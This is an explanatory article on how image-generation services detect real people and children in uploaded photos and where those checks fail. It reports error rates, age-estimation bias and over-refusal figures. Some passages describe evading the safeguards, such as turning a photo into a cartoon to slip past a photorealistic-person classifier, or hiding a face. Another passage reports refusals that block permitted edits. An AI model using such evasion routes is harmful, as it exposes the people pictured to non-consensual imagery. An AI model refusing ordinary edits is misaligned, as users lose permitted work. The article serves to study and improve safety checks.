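# How image models detect real people in uploaded pictures and apply stricter rules

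## What a real-person check is and where it sits

A real-person check is the step in an image-generation service that decides whether an uploaded picture shows a real person, so that stricter rules can apply to its use. Services need this step because current image models can edit existing pictures as well as create new ones. A user can give ChatGPT's image tool or Google's Gemini a photograph and a sentence of instructions, and get back the same scene with a different background, haircut or clothes. Most of these edits are harmless, but some put people into scenes that never took place, and some are non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A person, living or dead, is identifiable if their face or other features make them recognisable as a particular individual. Grok, the chatbot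 of Elon Musk's company xAI, became notorious for this kind of abuse in 2026.

Companies have no common name for the check, and some split it across several components. Following one picture through a service is the easiest way to see where the check sits.

### One upload, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo of a colleague on a beach and asks for different clothes. With the same photo, the user might ask for a navy suit, because the staff page needs a portrait, or for lingerie.

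In ChatGPT, the chat model handles the request first. It can refuse to start the image tool, according to *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the image generator it built into ChatGPT that year. The chat model may well refuse the lingerie request at this point. If it does start the tool, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) examine the text and the picture and can block the job before the generator draws anything.

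The real-person check belongs to this stage. For the 2025 model, OpenAI ran every upload through a classifier with three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. A photorealistic person is one who looks photographed, whether or not that person exists. The colleague's photo should be labeled "photorealistic adult", and the suit edit can then go ahead under OpenAI's safeguards for pictures of people. If her young son were also in the photo, the label should be "photorealistic child", because the classifier is meant to give that label to any picture with both an adult and a child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded pictures of photorealistic children.

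The generator produces an image only after this, and one more check follows before the user sees it. In 2025 that check combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a "reasoning monitor", a model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to text and images. Checking the output catches requests that look innocent. For example, a request for "something lighter for the heat" could produce an image that is close to nude.

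OpenAI has kept this order but changed some of the parts. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a single reasoning model checks the text and image inputs and later the finished picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also lists a check for malicious edits that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together. This is probably the most useful check for the colleague. A beach photo is harmless by itself, and "change the clothes to lingerie" could refer to a shop mannequin, so a filter that looks at only one of them has little evidence of a malicious edit. Neither card mentions the three-label classifier. It may still run as a separate step, or the reasoning model may have replaced it.

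Google runs its checks in much the same order. Google Cloud's developer documentation for Gemini's image models describes a refusal by the model itself, a filter on the prompt and a filter on the output, each with its own signal to the developer. The filters also return numerical codes for the reason, including codes for children, for photorealistic celebrities, and for any person or face in the output when the developer's settings do not allow people. An upload can trigger a code too. The documentation for Google's video model Veo includes a sample error in which the service rejects an input image with a celebrity code. No code is specific to private adults, so the colleague on the beach counts only as a person in these categories, and her protection against the lingerie edit comes from the separate filter for sexual content.

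### Six questions about one picture

"Does this show a real person?" bundles together several questions, which need quite different evidence.

- Is there a person in the picture? Face detection, which finds that a face is present without asking whose it is, usually answers this. Someone with their back to the camera calls for a detector of whole bodies.
- Does the person look photographed? A classifier can judge this from the general appearance of the picture. It has to separate photographs from stylised images, meaning drawings, paintings, cartoons, renders and filtered photos that do not look like photographs.
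- Is the person a child? Software estimates age from appearance. It needs a face or a body to work on, but no name.
- Does the person exist? The picture alone often cannot settle this, since a generated face may look every bit as photographic as a real one. A provenance mark (signed metadata or a hidden watermark that records how an image was made) can help, and so can a match with somebody known.
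- Who is it? This takes face recognition, which compares the face with stored faces, or some other clue such as a caption.
- Has the person agreed to the edit? Nothing in the pixels answers this. The evidence has to come from outside the picture, from the uploader or from the person shown.

OpenAI's written rules depend on whether a person exists and has consented. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images of any real individual without that individual's explicit consent. The current rule, in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), is narrower in one respect, in that it forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The 2025 classifier, however, measured photographic appearance and apparent age, which a program can detect in a fraction of a second. These are only proxies for existence and consent, so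 a generated portrait of nobody gets the strict treatment, while a recognisable cartoon of the colleague does not count as a photorealistic person.

The simplest evidence of consent is the uploader's word. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users of the video app Sora could upload pictures with people in them after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to the resulting videos than to videos made with "characters", a feature in which people supplied their own likeness and chose who could use it. The stricter limits make sense because a stranger's attestation proves little. This system was in place during Sora's last months, before OpenAI closed the product in April 2026.

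### Detection, recognition and face templates

Face recognition begins with detection, so the two are easy to confuse. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, describes the usual sequence. A detector finds the face, then may straighten, crop and shrink it, often to a square as small as 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called the face template. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, commonly between 0 and 1, which should be high only if the photos show the same person. No two photos of a face are identical, so even a correct match rarely gets a perfect score, and the operator has to choose the score above which the system declares a match.

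A service that only needs to detect whether a face is present can stop after the detector and doesn't need a template. Age estimation also examines the face, but doesn't compare it with anyone else's. In testimony, NIST, the US standards agency, has similarly distinguished between detection, analysis of attributes such as age, and recognition.

In ordinary usage, "facial recognition" has a looser meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, found no universally accepted definition, and it cites a 2021 Government Accountability Office report that also counted detection and analysis as facial recognition. Users therefore learn little from a company's statement that it does or does not use facial recognition unless the company also says which steps it runs.

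Recognition comes in two forms. Verification compares a face with one stored reference to check that someone is the expected person, as a passport gate does. Identification searches a whole collection to find out who someone is. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, stresses in *Biometric recognition* that identification can only find people already enrolled in the collection. A service can build a collection of film stars and heads of government, but a user's colleague will not be in it. To name that colleague, the service would need reference photos of almost everyone, and OpenAI forbids its customers to use its tools for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

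The distinction between detection and recognition also matters legally. According to the ICO, a photo of a face becomes a source of biometric data only when software extracts features from it that could single the person out.

### Counting the errors

Most checks produce a score, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold. In an invented example of how the threshold affects results, a service receives 1,000 uploads, 200 of which show a real person. The check scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the service tries two thresholds.

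| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Real people missed (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Other pictures flagged (false positives) | 40 | 8 |
| Recall | 190 / 200 = 95% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Precision | 190 / 230 = 83% | 160 / 168 = 95% |

Recall is the share of pictures of real people that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that do show real people. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 32 wrong flags but lets 30 more real people through. According to Google's teaching material on machine learning, changing the threshold to improve one figure tends to worsen the other, and the right balance depends on which mistake is more serious. OpenAI openly tuned its 2025 classifier for children to label doubtful cases "child", accepting that it would sometimes label young-looking adults as minors.

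Precision also depends on how common the true cases are. Suppose the check is for public figures, and only 20 of the 1,000 uploads show one. If it still catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 19 pictures of public figures and 49 others, so precision drops to 28% even though the software is no worse than before. A check for something rare will wrongly flag many pictures unless its false alarm rate is also very low.

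A false positive does not always block the user. The flag only brings in the stricter rules, and someone brightening the sky behind a wrongly flagged mannequin may never notice them. Even when the check correctly finds a real person in the beach photo, a later filter can block the navy suit, which the policy allows. A better person detector would not fix this over-refusal.

### Why uploads raise the stakes

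Before image models accepted uploads, the people at risk were mainly famous, because a model that works from text alone can draw a person's likeness only if its training data included enough pictures of them. Its picture of a head of government may be recognisable, but if a user names a colleague, the model invents a face. OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E models from producing any images of public figures.

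When a user uploads a photo of someone, the model doesn't need to know already what that person looks like. Anyone who has been photographed is therefore a possible subject, and a list of protected names doesn't help people who aren't on it. Better editing makes the problem worse. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details while changing its setting or style, and acknowledges in the same document that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, make deepfakes more convincing. An edited staff-page portrait has to look like the colleague to be useful, and so does a picture made to humiliate her.

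A service must therefore weigh two risks. If the check misses a person, the service may produce an image that harms somebody who never used it. If the check or the rules behind it are too strict, people cannot do ordinary things with their own photos. A post on Google's developer forum, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, shows how little it can take to trigger a filter, although it concerns an older model and a text prompt with no upload. The developer asked for a close-up of "John Smith", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The service withheld every image and returned a code that Google's documentation for Gemini lists under "celebrity".

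OpenAI measured both safety and over-refusal in 2025. On prompts from human testers trying to break the rules, the chat model's refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 0.941 to 0.856. On text prompts that imitated everyday use, the second score barely fell. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued at the time for leaning towards freedom. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports her view that employees of an AI lab should not decide what other people may create.

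Her argument is strongest where the user is the only person affected. But an uploaded picture often shows someone else, who doesn't have the same means of complaint. A user whose edit fails sees the refusal at once and can appeal to OpenAI, while the colleague may not know that anyone uploaded her photo.

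## Detecting a photorealistic person in an upload

Before a service can apply stricter rules to the colleague's beach photo, its software has to detect that the picture shows a person and looks like a photograph. This is a fairly ordinary classification problem. Developers label a collection of pictures and use them to train a neural network to predict the labels of new pictures.

### From labeled pictures to a decision

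During training, the network scores a picture for each possible label, and the training program adjusts the network slightly to raise the correct label's score. After many repetitions, the network can give a new picture a score for each label, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1. It learns whatever features distinguished the labels in its training pictures. If the drawings there were mostly flat cartoons, it may mistake a detailed 3D render for a photograph.

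Collecting pictures of people also raises a consent problem. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares 27 image collections researchers have used to test software for bias. Most were scraped from the internet, and only four come with any mention that the people shown had agreed.

How a service treats an upload depends on both the scores and the rule it applies to them. Suppose the colleague is 23, and the network gives her photo scores of 0.02 for "no photorealistic person", 0.58 for "adult" and 0.40 for "child". A service that goes by the highest score treats her as an adult, but one that applies "child" whenever that score exceeds 0.30 treats her as a child.

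The service then assigns each label an action, which it can change without retraining the network. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's image models through its cloud service, varies the action by customer. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, the service blocks photorealistic images of minors by default, but customers can apply for access and enterprise-tier customers get it automatically.

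### OpenAI's three labels and their results

The best-documented classifier of this kind appears in OpenAI's March 2025 addendum. It has three labels, and OpenAI built it from an under-18 classifier already used for Sora. Pictures that show both adults and children are labeled "child". Otherwise, anyone could have evaded the launch ban on editing children by choosing a photo that included a parent. But the rule also meant that a mother could not have used ChatGPT at launch to remove a stranger from the background of a photo of herself and her son.

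OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 pictures of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not.

| True category | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier was very good at finding people but much worse at telling adults from children. It missed only about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people, but it failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. At most about 20 of those adults could have been missed entirely, so it must have labeled roughly 186 to 206 adults (20% to 22%) as children.

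OpenAI did not publish the confusion matrix, a table that sets the true category of each picture against the label it received. The published figures allow a partial reconstruction, which is approximate because they are rounded:

| True category | Labeled "child" | Labeled "adult" | Labeled "no person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child (1,113) | 1,080 | 13–33 | 0–20 |
| Adult (919) | 186–206 | 713 | 0–20 |
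| No photorealistic person (about 1,970) | 65–85 | 145–165 | about 1,750 |

The ranges in the first row matter most. The classifier failed to label about 33 children as "child", so the ban on edits didn't apply to them, but the figures don't show how many it labeled "adult" and how many "no photorealistic person". A child labeled "adult" would still have had the safeguards for pictures of people, but this classifier wouldn't have triggered even those for a child labeled "no photorealistic person".

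Even the full matrix wouldn't show whether the 200 or so adults labeled "child" were mostly 19 or mostly 40, or whether the people the classifier missed had small or hidden faces. OpenAI also reported results for only one classifier setting, so outsiders can't tell how many of those adults a less cautious setting would have labeled correctly, or how many more children it would have missed.

### How often a flag is right

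A precision of 0.905 means that about nine flags in ten are right in a collection like OpenAI's test set, where about half the pictures showed a photorealistic person. The proportion may differ in everyday use, where such pictures may be more or less common.

To see what happens with a different mix, start from the test results. The classifier correctly flagged about 2,013 pictures. At a precision of 0.905, it must have flagged about 2,224 in total, so about 210 flags were wrong. Those 210 came from some 1,970 pictures without a photorealistic person, which gives a false alarm rate of about 11%. Applying that rate and the recall of 0.99 to 1,000 uploads gives these results:

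| Uploads showing a photorealistic person | Correct flags | Wrong flags | People missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 97 | 1 | 51% |
| 300 | 297 | 75 | 3 | 80% |
| 500 | 495 | 54 | 5 | 90% |
| 800 | 792 | 21 | 8 | 97% |

If one upload in ten shows a person, then, only about half of the flags are right. OpenAI has not published the real share.

The 51% is probably pessimistic because the test set was harder than ordinary uploads. OpenAI describes the test pictures without a photorealistic person as non-photorealistic pictures of children and adults, which are among the hardest to rule out. Ordinary uploads also include screenshots, logos and landscapes, which a classifier should rarely mistake for a person. The false alarm rate on ordinary uploads could therefore be well below 11%.

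Even the small miss rates in the table can add up to many missed people at high volume. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to The Next Web, but it doesn't say how many of these start from an upload. If only one in a hundred started from a photo of a person, a detector with a recall of 0.99 would still miss 300,000 of those photos a week.

### Why doubtful cases count as children

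OpenAI's choice to label borderline cases "child" makes sense because wrongly blocking an edit of an adult does much less harm than letting strangers edit a picture of a child. OpenAI also scans uploads for known and new child sexual abuse material and runs a separate classifier for sexual content involving minors, but neither would stop someone from putting a child into a humiliating, nonsexual scene.

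Some margin is unavoidable because software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) presents NIST's continuing tests of age estimation software on about eleven million official photos. In the results up to August 2025, the best algorithms misjudged the age of people between 18 and 24 by 1.9 to 2.6 years on average, depending on the type of photo.

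Shops that sell alcohol have the same problem, and many solve it by asking for identification from anyone who looks under 25. NIST tested this policy with several cut-off ages. The table below shows the results for one of the most accurate algorithms, from the company Regula, with a legal limit of 18. The last column shows the calculated results for a perfect age estimator.

| Cut-off age | Minors who pass as adults | Adults below the cut-off | Same, with perfect estimates |
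|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The figures for minors are weighted toward older teenagers, who are more likely to try, while those for adults weight every year of age from 18 to 71 equally. Seven of those 54 years are below 25, so even perfect software would stop 13% of adults at that cut-off. Almost all of the burden on adults therefore comes from the margin between 18 and 25. A more accurate algorithm helps adults only if the operator uses the improvement to lower the cut-off.

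These percentages don't apply to OpenAI's classifier, which outputs a label rather than an age. But an image service faces the same trade-off in a more severe form than a shop does. A 22-year-old customer can show a driving licence, but OpenAI described no way to prove the age of someone in an uploaded photo, who may not even be the user.

The burden also falls repeatedly on the same people. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The estimates varied from day to day, although he always posed in much the same way. The first algorithms NIST tested also overestimated his age by about five years, often throughout the whole period. If the software instead underestimates an adult's age, some edits may work one day and fail another, and they may never work if the error is large enough.

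Older adults are less likely to be mistaken for children. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) checks FairFace, a widely used classifier for age, sex and race, against photos of people of known age. Most of FairFace's mistakes put people into a neighbouring age band, such as 40–59 instead of 20–39, so it should seldom mistake a 50-year-old for a child.

### Errors by skin tone, sex and age

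OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the classifier's errors by skin tone, sex or exact age. The bias results in its addendum are about the people in generated images. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar software.

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labeled 16,256 pictures from a standard face detection test collection by the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in them. The researchers then trained a common detector, YOLOv5, and compared its recall across groups. It found a notably smaller share of the Black faces. When they left each ethnic group out of the training pictures in turn, leaving out Black people widened the gaps between groups the most.

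These results are somewhat uncertain because one person did all the labeling and about 71% of the labels were "White", which left the other groups fairly small. But earlier studies, as summarised by Moussi and colleagues, also found that detectors do worse on people with darker skin. On sex, one earlier study found that detectors favoured women, while another found that they favoured men.

The gap between the sexes is clearer for age estimation. In NIST's results, 30 of the 33 algorithms let more girls than boys aged 14 to 17 pass as adults when the cut-off was 25. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-checking company, passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. Part of the gap could come from a different mix of ages among the girls and boys, but NIST found the same general pattern among 17-year-olds alone.

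Region of birth can matter even more. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but only 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.4% of those born in East Asia. If a real-person check made similar errors, a teenage girl from East Africa would be much more likely than the others to get the weaker protection given to adults.

Neither source measures skin tone directly. NIST used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, partly because an algorithm may respond to the shape of a jaw or brow as well as to skin. Moussi and colleagues avoided skin tone because lighting changes it so much in photos. Barack Obama's skin tone, for example, looks different in two pictures from their collection.

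The gaps appear to be shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic differences both fell among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results. The lowest rate of minors passing the age-25 cut-off was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

Findings on how accurately software estimates children's ages seem contradictory. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites research in which accuracy "collapses" for adolescents, and notes that software trained mostly on adults estimates children's ages poorly. But NIST found smaller errors for children than for adults in a set of Mexican visa photos. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

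This is probably because the two measure different things. A two-year error still leaves a six-year-old classified as a child, but it can classify a 17-year-old as an adult. For a real-person check, the useful figure is the share of teenagers placed in the wrong age group, which a good average across all children can hide.

### Small, turned, covered and crowded faces

Official photos mostly show one person looking into the camera in decent light. Uploads are much messier, and accuracy drops in worse conditions. NIST compared photos from immigration offices with webcam pictures taken at border crossings, where contrast was lower and more heads were turned. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error in age estimates rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years for Yoti's newest algorithm and from 2.2 to 2.6 for Regula's. Glasses also affected many of the estimates. In a one-minute phone video of a NIST researcher,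 the estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned.

Tests often leave out the hardest faces. Moussi and colleagues removed every picture with a face that was extremely blurred, extremely covered, or smaller than 0.15% of the image. They had good reason to, since a group with blurrier photos would otherwise have looked harder to detect. But such faces are common in holiday photos, and the results provide little evidence of how well detectors find them.

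Small faces are a particular problem for classifiers that look at the whole picture, because many of them shrink it first. In a picture 1,024 pixels square, a face that covers 0.15% of the area is about 40 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels square, a common size, the face is about 9 pixels wide and has almost no detail left for judging age. A separate face detector can work on the full-size picture and cut out each face before it loses detail. OpenAI has not said which method it uses.

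When a person's face is small, turned away or covered, their body can still provide some evidence of their age. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* describes MiVOLO, an age estimator that analyzes the face and body together. A classifier that sees the whole picture could also use the body, but it could learn unreliable shortcuts, such as treating anyone in a playground as a child.

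A detector is more likely to find at least one person in a crowded picture, but the picture is harder to label correctly. The detector can miss nine faces out of ten and still correctly detect that someone is present. But if the only child is among the missed faces, the system applies the adult rules to the whole picture.

The opposite error, applying the child rules to a photo of adults, also becomes more likely with each additional adult. Suppose a service checks each face separately, mistakes one adult in 20 for a child, and applies the child rules if it detects any child. For a photo of ten adults, the chance of mistaking at least one for a child is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the errors are independent. OpenAI's classifier labels the picture as a whole, so this calculation doesn't describe it directly, but any check designed to label a mixed group of adults and children as "child" will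 tend to mislabel group photos of adults more often.

### After the 2025 classifier

OpenAI's newer safety documents describe a broader system and give less detail about how it detects people in uploads. The September 2026 system card for Images 2.5 lists image classifiers that can block an upload, alongside the reasoning model that now checks both inputs and outputs. It also mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" without explaining what they evaluate. The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 uses nearly the same words. Both cards report how often harmful images get past the system as a whole, but neither gives precision or recall for detecting a person or a child.

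Unlike a classifier with three fixed labels, a reasoning model can take the user's request into account, but its judgments of age may be less consistent. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision, without special training for the task, on photos of people of known age. All three showed demographic biases and gave different estimates depending on the wording of the question. The error rate of OpenAI's monitor could now be much lower, because the tested models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, and because OpenAI trains the monitor specifically for safety work. OpenAI has published no figure that would confirm this.

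## Drawings, filters and hidden faces that still identify someone

Someone who wants a lingerie picture of a colleague could first ask for a cartoon version of her beach photo, which looks like a harmless request. If the service then treats the cartoon as a new picture, it finds no photorealistic person and doesn't apply the stricter rules, even though her coworkers would still recognize her.

Two things can go wrong with stylised images. The classifier can misjudge the style, for instance by labelling a heavily filtered selfie as a painting, and better training pictures should make that less common. It can also correctly label a picture as a drawing even though the drawing shows a recognisable person. A more accurate classifier wouldn't fix this second problem, because the rule depends on the picture's style when it should depend on whether the person can be recognised.

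OpenAI's three-label classifier had this gap. So did the 2025 launch rules for its video model Sora 2, which restricted uploads "that feature a photorealistic person", according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

### The border between photo and drawing

Filters make it harder to say whether a picture counts as a photograph. A picture still looks like a photograph after a beauty filter smooths the skin, but not after an oil-paint filter is applied at full strength. Even people will disagree about how to label some pictures between these two extremes.

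OpenAI published an early test of this border in OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for the first version of its video generator. Sora could animate an uploaded picture. OpenAI's policy was to reject realistic pictures of children but allow fictitious ones, such as cartoons and sketches, if they were not sexual. The classifier was therefore supposed to flag a child only if the picture was realistic. OpenAI tried it on 4,974 pictures:

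| True category | Pictures | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The card swaps the accuracies of the two adult groups and rounds one of them to 99.28%. As a result, it implies that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of real adults, when the actual figure was 2.6%.

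The classifier missed only 34 realistic children, but it wrongly flagged 323 of the drawn ones, almost a third. Those drawings made up 88% of its wrong flags, and without them its precision would have been 97% instead of 81%. It seems to have been much better at detecting children than at telling drawn children from realistic ones.

The test shows very little about how well the classifier separates photographed adults from painted ones. The correct result for both was "not flagged", so the classifier could have confused them constantly without lowering its score. The three-label classifier of 2025 did have to separate them. By the reconstruction in the previous section, it labeled 3% to 4% of the non-photorealistic pictures "child", compared with 16% in the Sora test. This is only a rough sign of progress, because OpenAI may have used harder drawings in one test than in the other.

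Those 323 flags may or may not be mistakes, depending on the labeling rule. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), annotators choose "Child" if they think it more likely than not that someone in the picture is under 18, and sculptures, drawings and cartoon characters count. Under that rule, the 323 flagged drawings would be correct and the other 727 would be misses. Sora's classifier would then have a precision of 98% and a recall of 71%, instead of 81% and 98%.

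### Why face recognition weakens on drawings

Software could use face recognition to try to identify the person in a drawing, but the technique gets much worse as pictures look less like photographs.

Most recognition networks are trained on large collections of photos, which don't prepare them for a face with no pores or shadows. An anime portrait simplifies the whole face, a painting replaces skin with brushwork, and a caricature also moves and resizes the features. The network may mistake a change in texture or colour for a different person. Before recognition, the software usually straightens the face using a few landmarks, which works less well for a character whose eyes fill a third of the face, and the detector may find no face at all in a flat cartoon.

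Yun, Lee and colleagues measured the loss in *StyleID* (2026). They used three image generators to restyle portrait photos in ten styles, such as watercolour and anime, at seven strengths. They then asked 68 people whether a photo and a restyled picture showed the same person, and kept only the pairs that people judged correctly. They ran these pairs through ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, and through their own network, also called StyleID, which they had trained on restyled faces that people could still recognise. The table shows the share of same-person pairs each network accepted when the threshold was set to accept 1% of different-person pairs.

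| Pictures compared | ArcFace | StyleID |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary photos | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| Photo and picture from the three generators | 76% | 90% |
| Photo and picture from two other methods | 37% | 74% |
| Photo and artist's sketch | 62% | 89% |

ArcFace was not trained on any of the styles, so an unfamiliar generator can't explain its fall from 76% to 37%. The pictures from the two other methods must have been harder for it. One possible reason is that developers of restyling tools often use face recognition software to preserve the likeness, which would inflate ArcFace's results on those tools' output.

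The threshold also causes missed matches, because similarity scores tend to be lower for drawings and a threshold that suits photos can reject nearly every true match. On the pictures from the two other methods, ArcFace's accuracy at a common threshold of 0.4 was exactly 50%. Half of the pairs were true matches, so a program that rejected every pair would have done equally well. The scores were still useful, because a randomly chosen true match scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 87% of the time. A service could recover some of these matches by lowering the threshold for drawings, but Yun and colleagues found that no single value worked across styles and tools.

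Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, tested ArcFace at a much stricter threshold, which accepts one false match in 10,000. ArcFace accepted 75% of the true matches for anime portraits and 57% for portraits with AI-generated make-up. The portraits with make-up still look like photos, so a real-person check should flag them, but a search for a known face might then fail.

They added a small module to ArcFace that estimates how far the styling has shifted the face's features and corrects for it. An operator can keep its stored templates, which it would have to recompute if it retrained the network. The module raised the two figures to 93% and 88%, but on anime pictures from generators it had not trained on, it raised the figure only from 52% to 60%. Retraining the whole network lowered the figure for those pictures to 32%.

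More training data may help. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized-Face*, built a collection of 4.6 million restyled pictures of 62,000 people, partly to detect violations of people's rights over their own portraits. They reported large gains from training on it. But when Yun and colleagues rebuilt the method and trained it on their own pictures, it accepted only 48% of the true matches for artists' sketches, fewer than plain ArcFace. The original data might have given a better result, but training on machine-made styles evidently doesn't guarantee good results on drawings by people.

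Exaggeration alone may not be the main obstacle to recognition. Psychologists make controlled caricatures by computing how a face differs from an average face and enlarging the differences. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites studies in which this improved recognition by people, and one in which it improved recognition by neural networks. That makes sense, since the procedure makes a face more distinctive and can leave its photographic texture alone, while an artist's caricature usually changes the texture too.

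### How well people recognise the same pictures

Yun and colleagues removed the pairs that people got wrong, so their test measures how often software misses a likeness that people noticed. It doesn't measure how often people notice one, so the table above can't be read as a comparison between people at 100% and ArcFace at 76%.

People do make mistakes with strongly stylised faces. In a separate experiment, 72 participants saw a photo and two restyled pictures, and tried to choose the one that showed the same person. Accuracy dropped as the styling got stronger, sharply for one generator and more gradually for the other two. Even a moderately good score can overstate how well participants recognised the face, because someone can often pick the right picture of two from the person's apparent sex. When the researchers looked at pictures with a recognition rate of about 70%, much of the likeness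 had gone.

In an older, harder test, reported in *Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (2021), 29 people matched stylised 3D heads to their source photos, choosing from five options that included the four most similar photos in the collection. They were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But there were only 16 heads, and the researchers were testing their own method, so the figure may not apply to other styles.

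These participants could all look at the photo while they decided. The colleague's workmates would have to rely on memory, but they have seen her face hundreds of times. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* notes, in discussing earlier research, that people's memory of familiar faces is robust to changes in the picture, unlike their memory of strangers. Tests with strangers therefore probably underestimate how easily her workmates, the audience most likely to matter to her, would recognise her in a cartoon.

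Software can also make recognizable caricatures. *CaricHarmony* (2026) presents a generator that combines one photo with a sketch of the desired face shape. The generator kept the likeness even in highly exaggerated caricatures, and it worked for unknown faces as well as celebrities.

### Identifying someone whose face is hidden

If the user crops the colleague's head out of the beach photo or covers it with an emoji, a face detector finds nothing, but her friends may recognise her by the tattoo on her shoulder. Forensic examiners also use skin marks, knuckles and the pattern of veins in a hand to identify people, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026).

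How useful such marks are depends on how someone made the picture. An edit that replaces only the clothes may leave a tattoo unchanged. A model that redraws the whole body could blur the tattoo, move it to the other shoulder or invent a birthmark. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether researchers have studied these features in synthetic images.

Other clues are weaker, but they can identify someone when combined. Many women have the same build, and thousands bought the same swimsuit. But if a woman posted the original photo last week, anyone who saw it will recognize her from the same swimsuit on the same beach. A caption with her name can identify her even if the body in the picture looks nothing like hers.

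An image service can use only some of this information. It can check the prompt for a name, as Sora's under-18 classifier checked both the text and the picture for references to minors. It can also run a body detector to find people whose faces aren't visible. But it can't determine which swimsuit her friends remember, and it has no access to a caption that the user adds after downloading the picture.

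### How similar is similar enough?

A precise definition of "identifiable" would make these cases easier to test. Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT looked for one in the law and guidance of England and Wales and of the United States. In these jurisdictions, whether an intimate image is an offence can depend on whether the person in it is identifiable. They found that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble a person, which features may count, or whether an automated tool has to reach the same decisions as a human investigator.

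If a user puts a colleague's face on another body, or changes only her clothes, the result necessarily contains her real likeness. It is harder to decide whether a picture shows a real person when a model generates it without a source photo, because it may reproduce a real face only in part.

A similarity score from face recognition software can't settle those cases. Mai and colleagues describe a study that used such scores to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. People who reviewed the matches found that some had no visible face, and they disputed that the faces in others were similar. Another study they cite found that people's judgments of identity differ from software scores, although its test pictures were made with older techniques.

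The alternative is to ask people. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which evaluates software for disguising faces, has a usable procedure. Raters see the original and altered pictures side by side. They tick which of four attributes still match (age to within about ten years, gender, ethnicity and expression), then choose "same person", "different people" or "unsure".

The third answer, "unsure", shows how many raters are in doubt. Suppose 100 raters compare the colleague's photo with a cartoon, and 45 choose "same person", 20 "different people" and 35 "unsure". With only two answers, the 35 would have to guess, and "same person" could get anywhere from 45 to 80 votes. With three, a service can see that the likeness is doubtful, and might treat it as identifiable if the request is sexual but ignore it if the request is to add a party hat.

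The choice of raters also matters. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of which people's faces image models have memorised, has raters say whether they recognise a celebrity before they score the likeness from 1 to 5. This separates raters who know the face from those who don't. For a private person, testers would have to recruit people who know her, which is feasible for a few volunteers but not for a test set of thousands.

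### Keeping the protection after the picture changes

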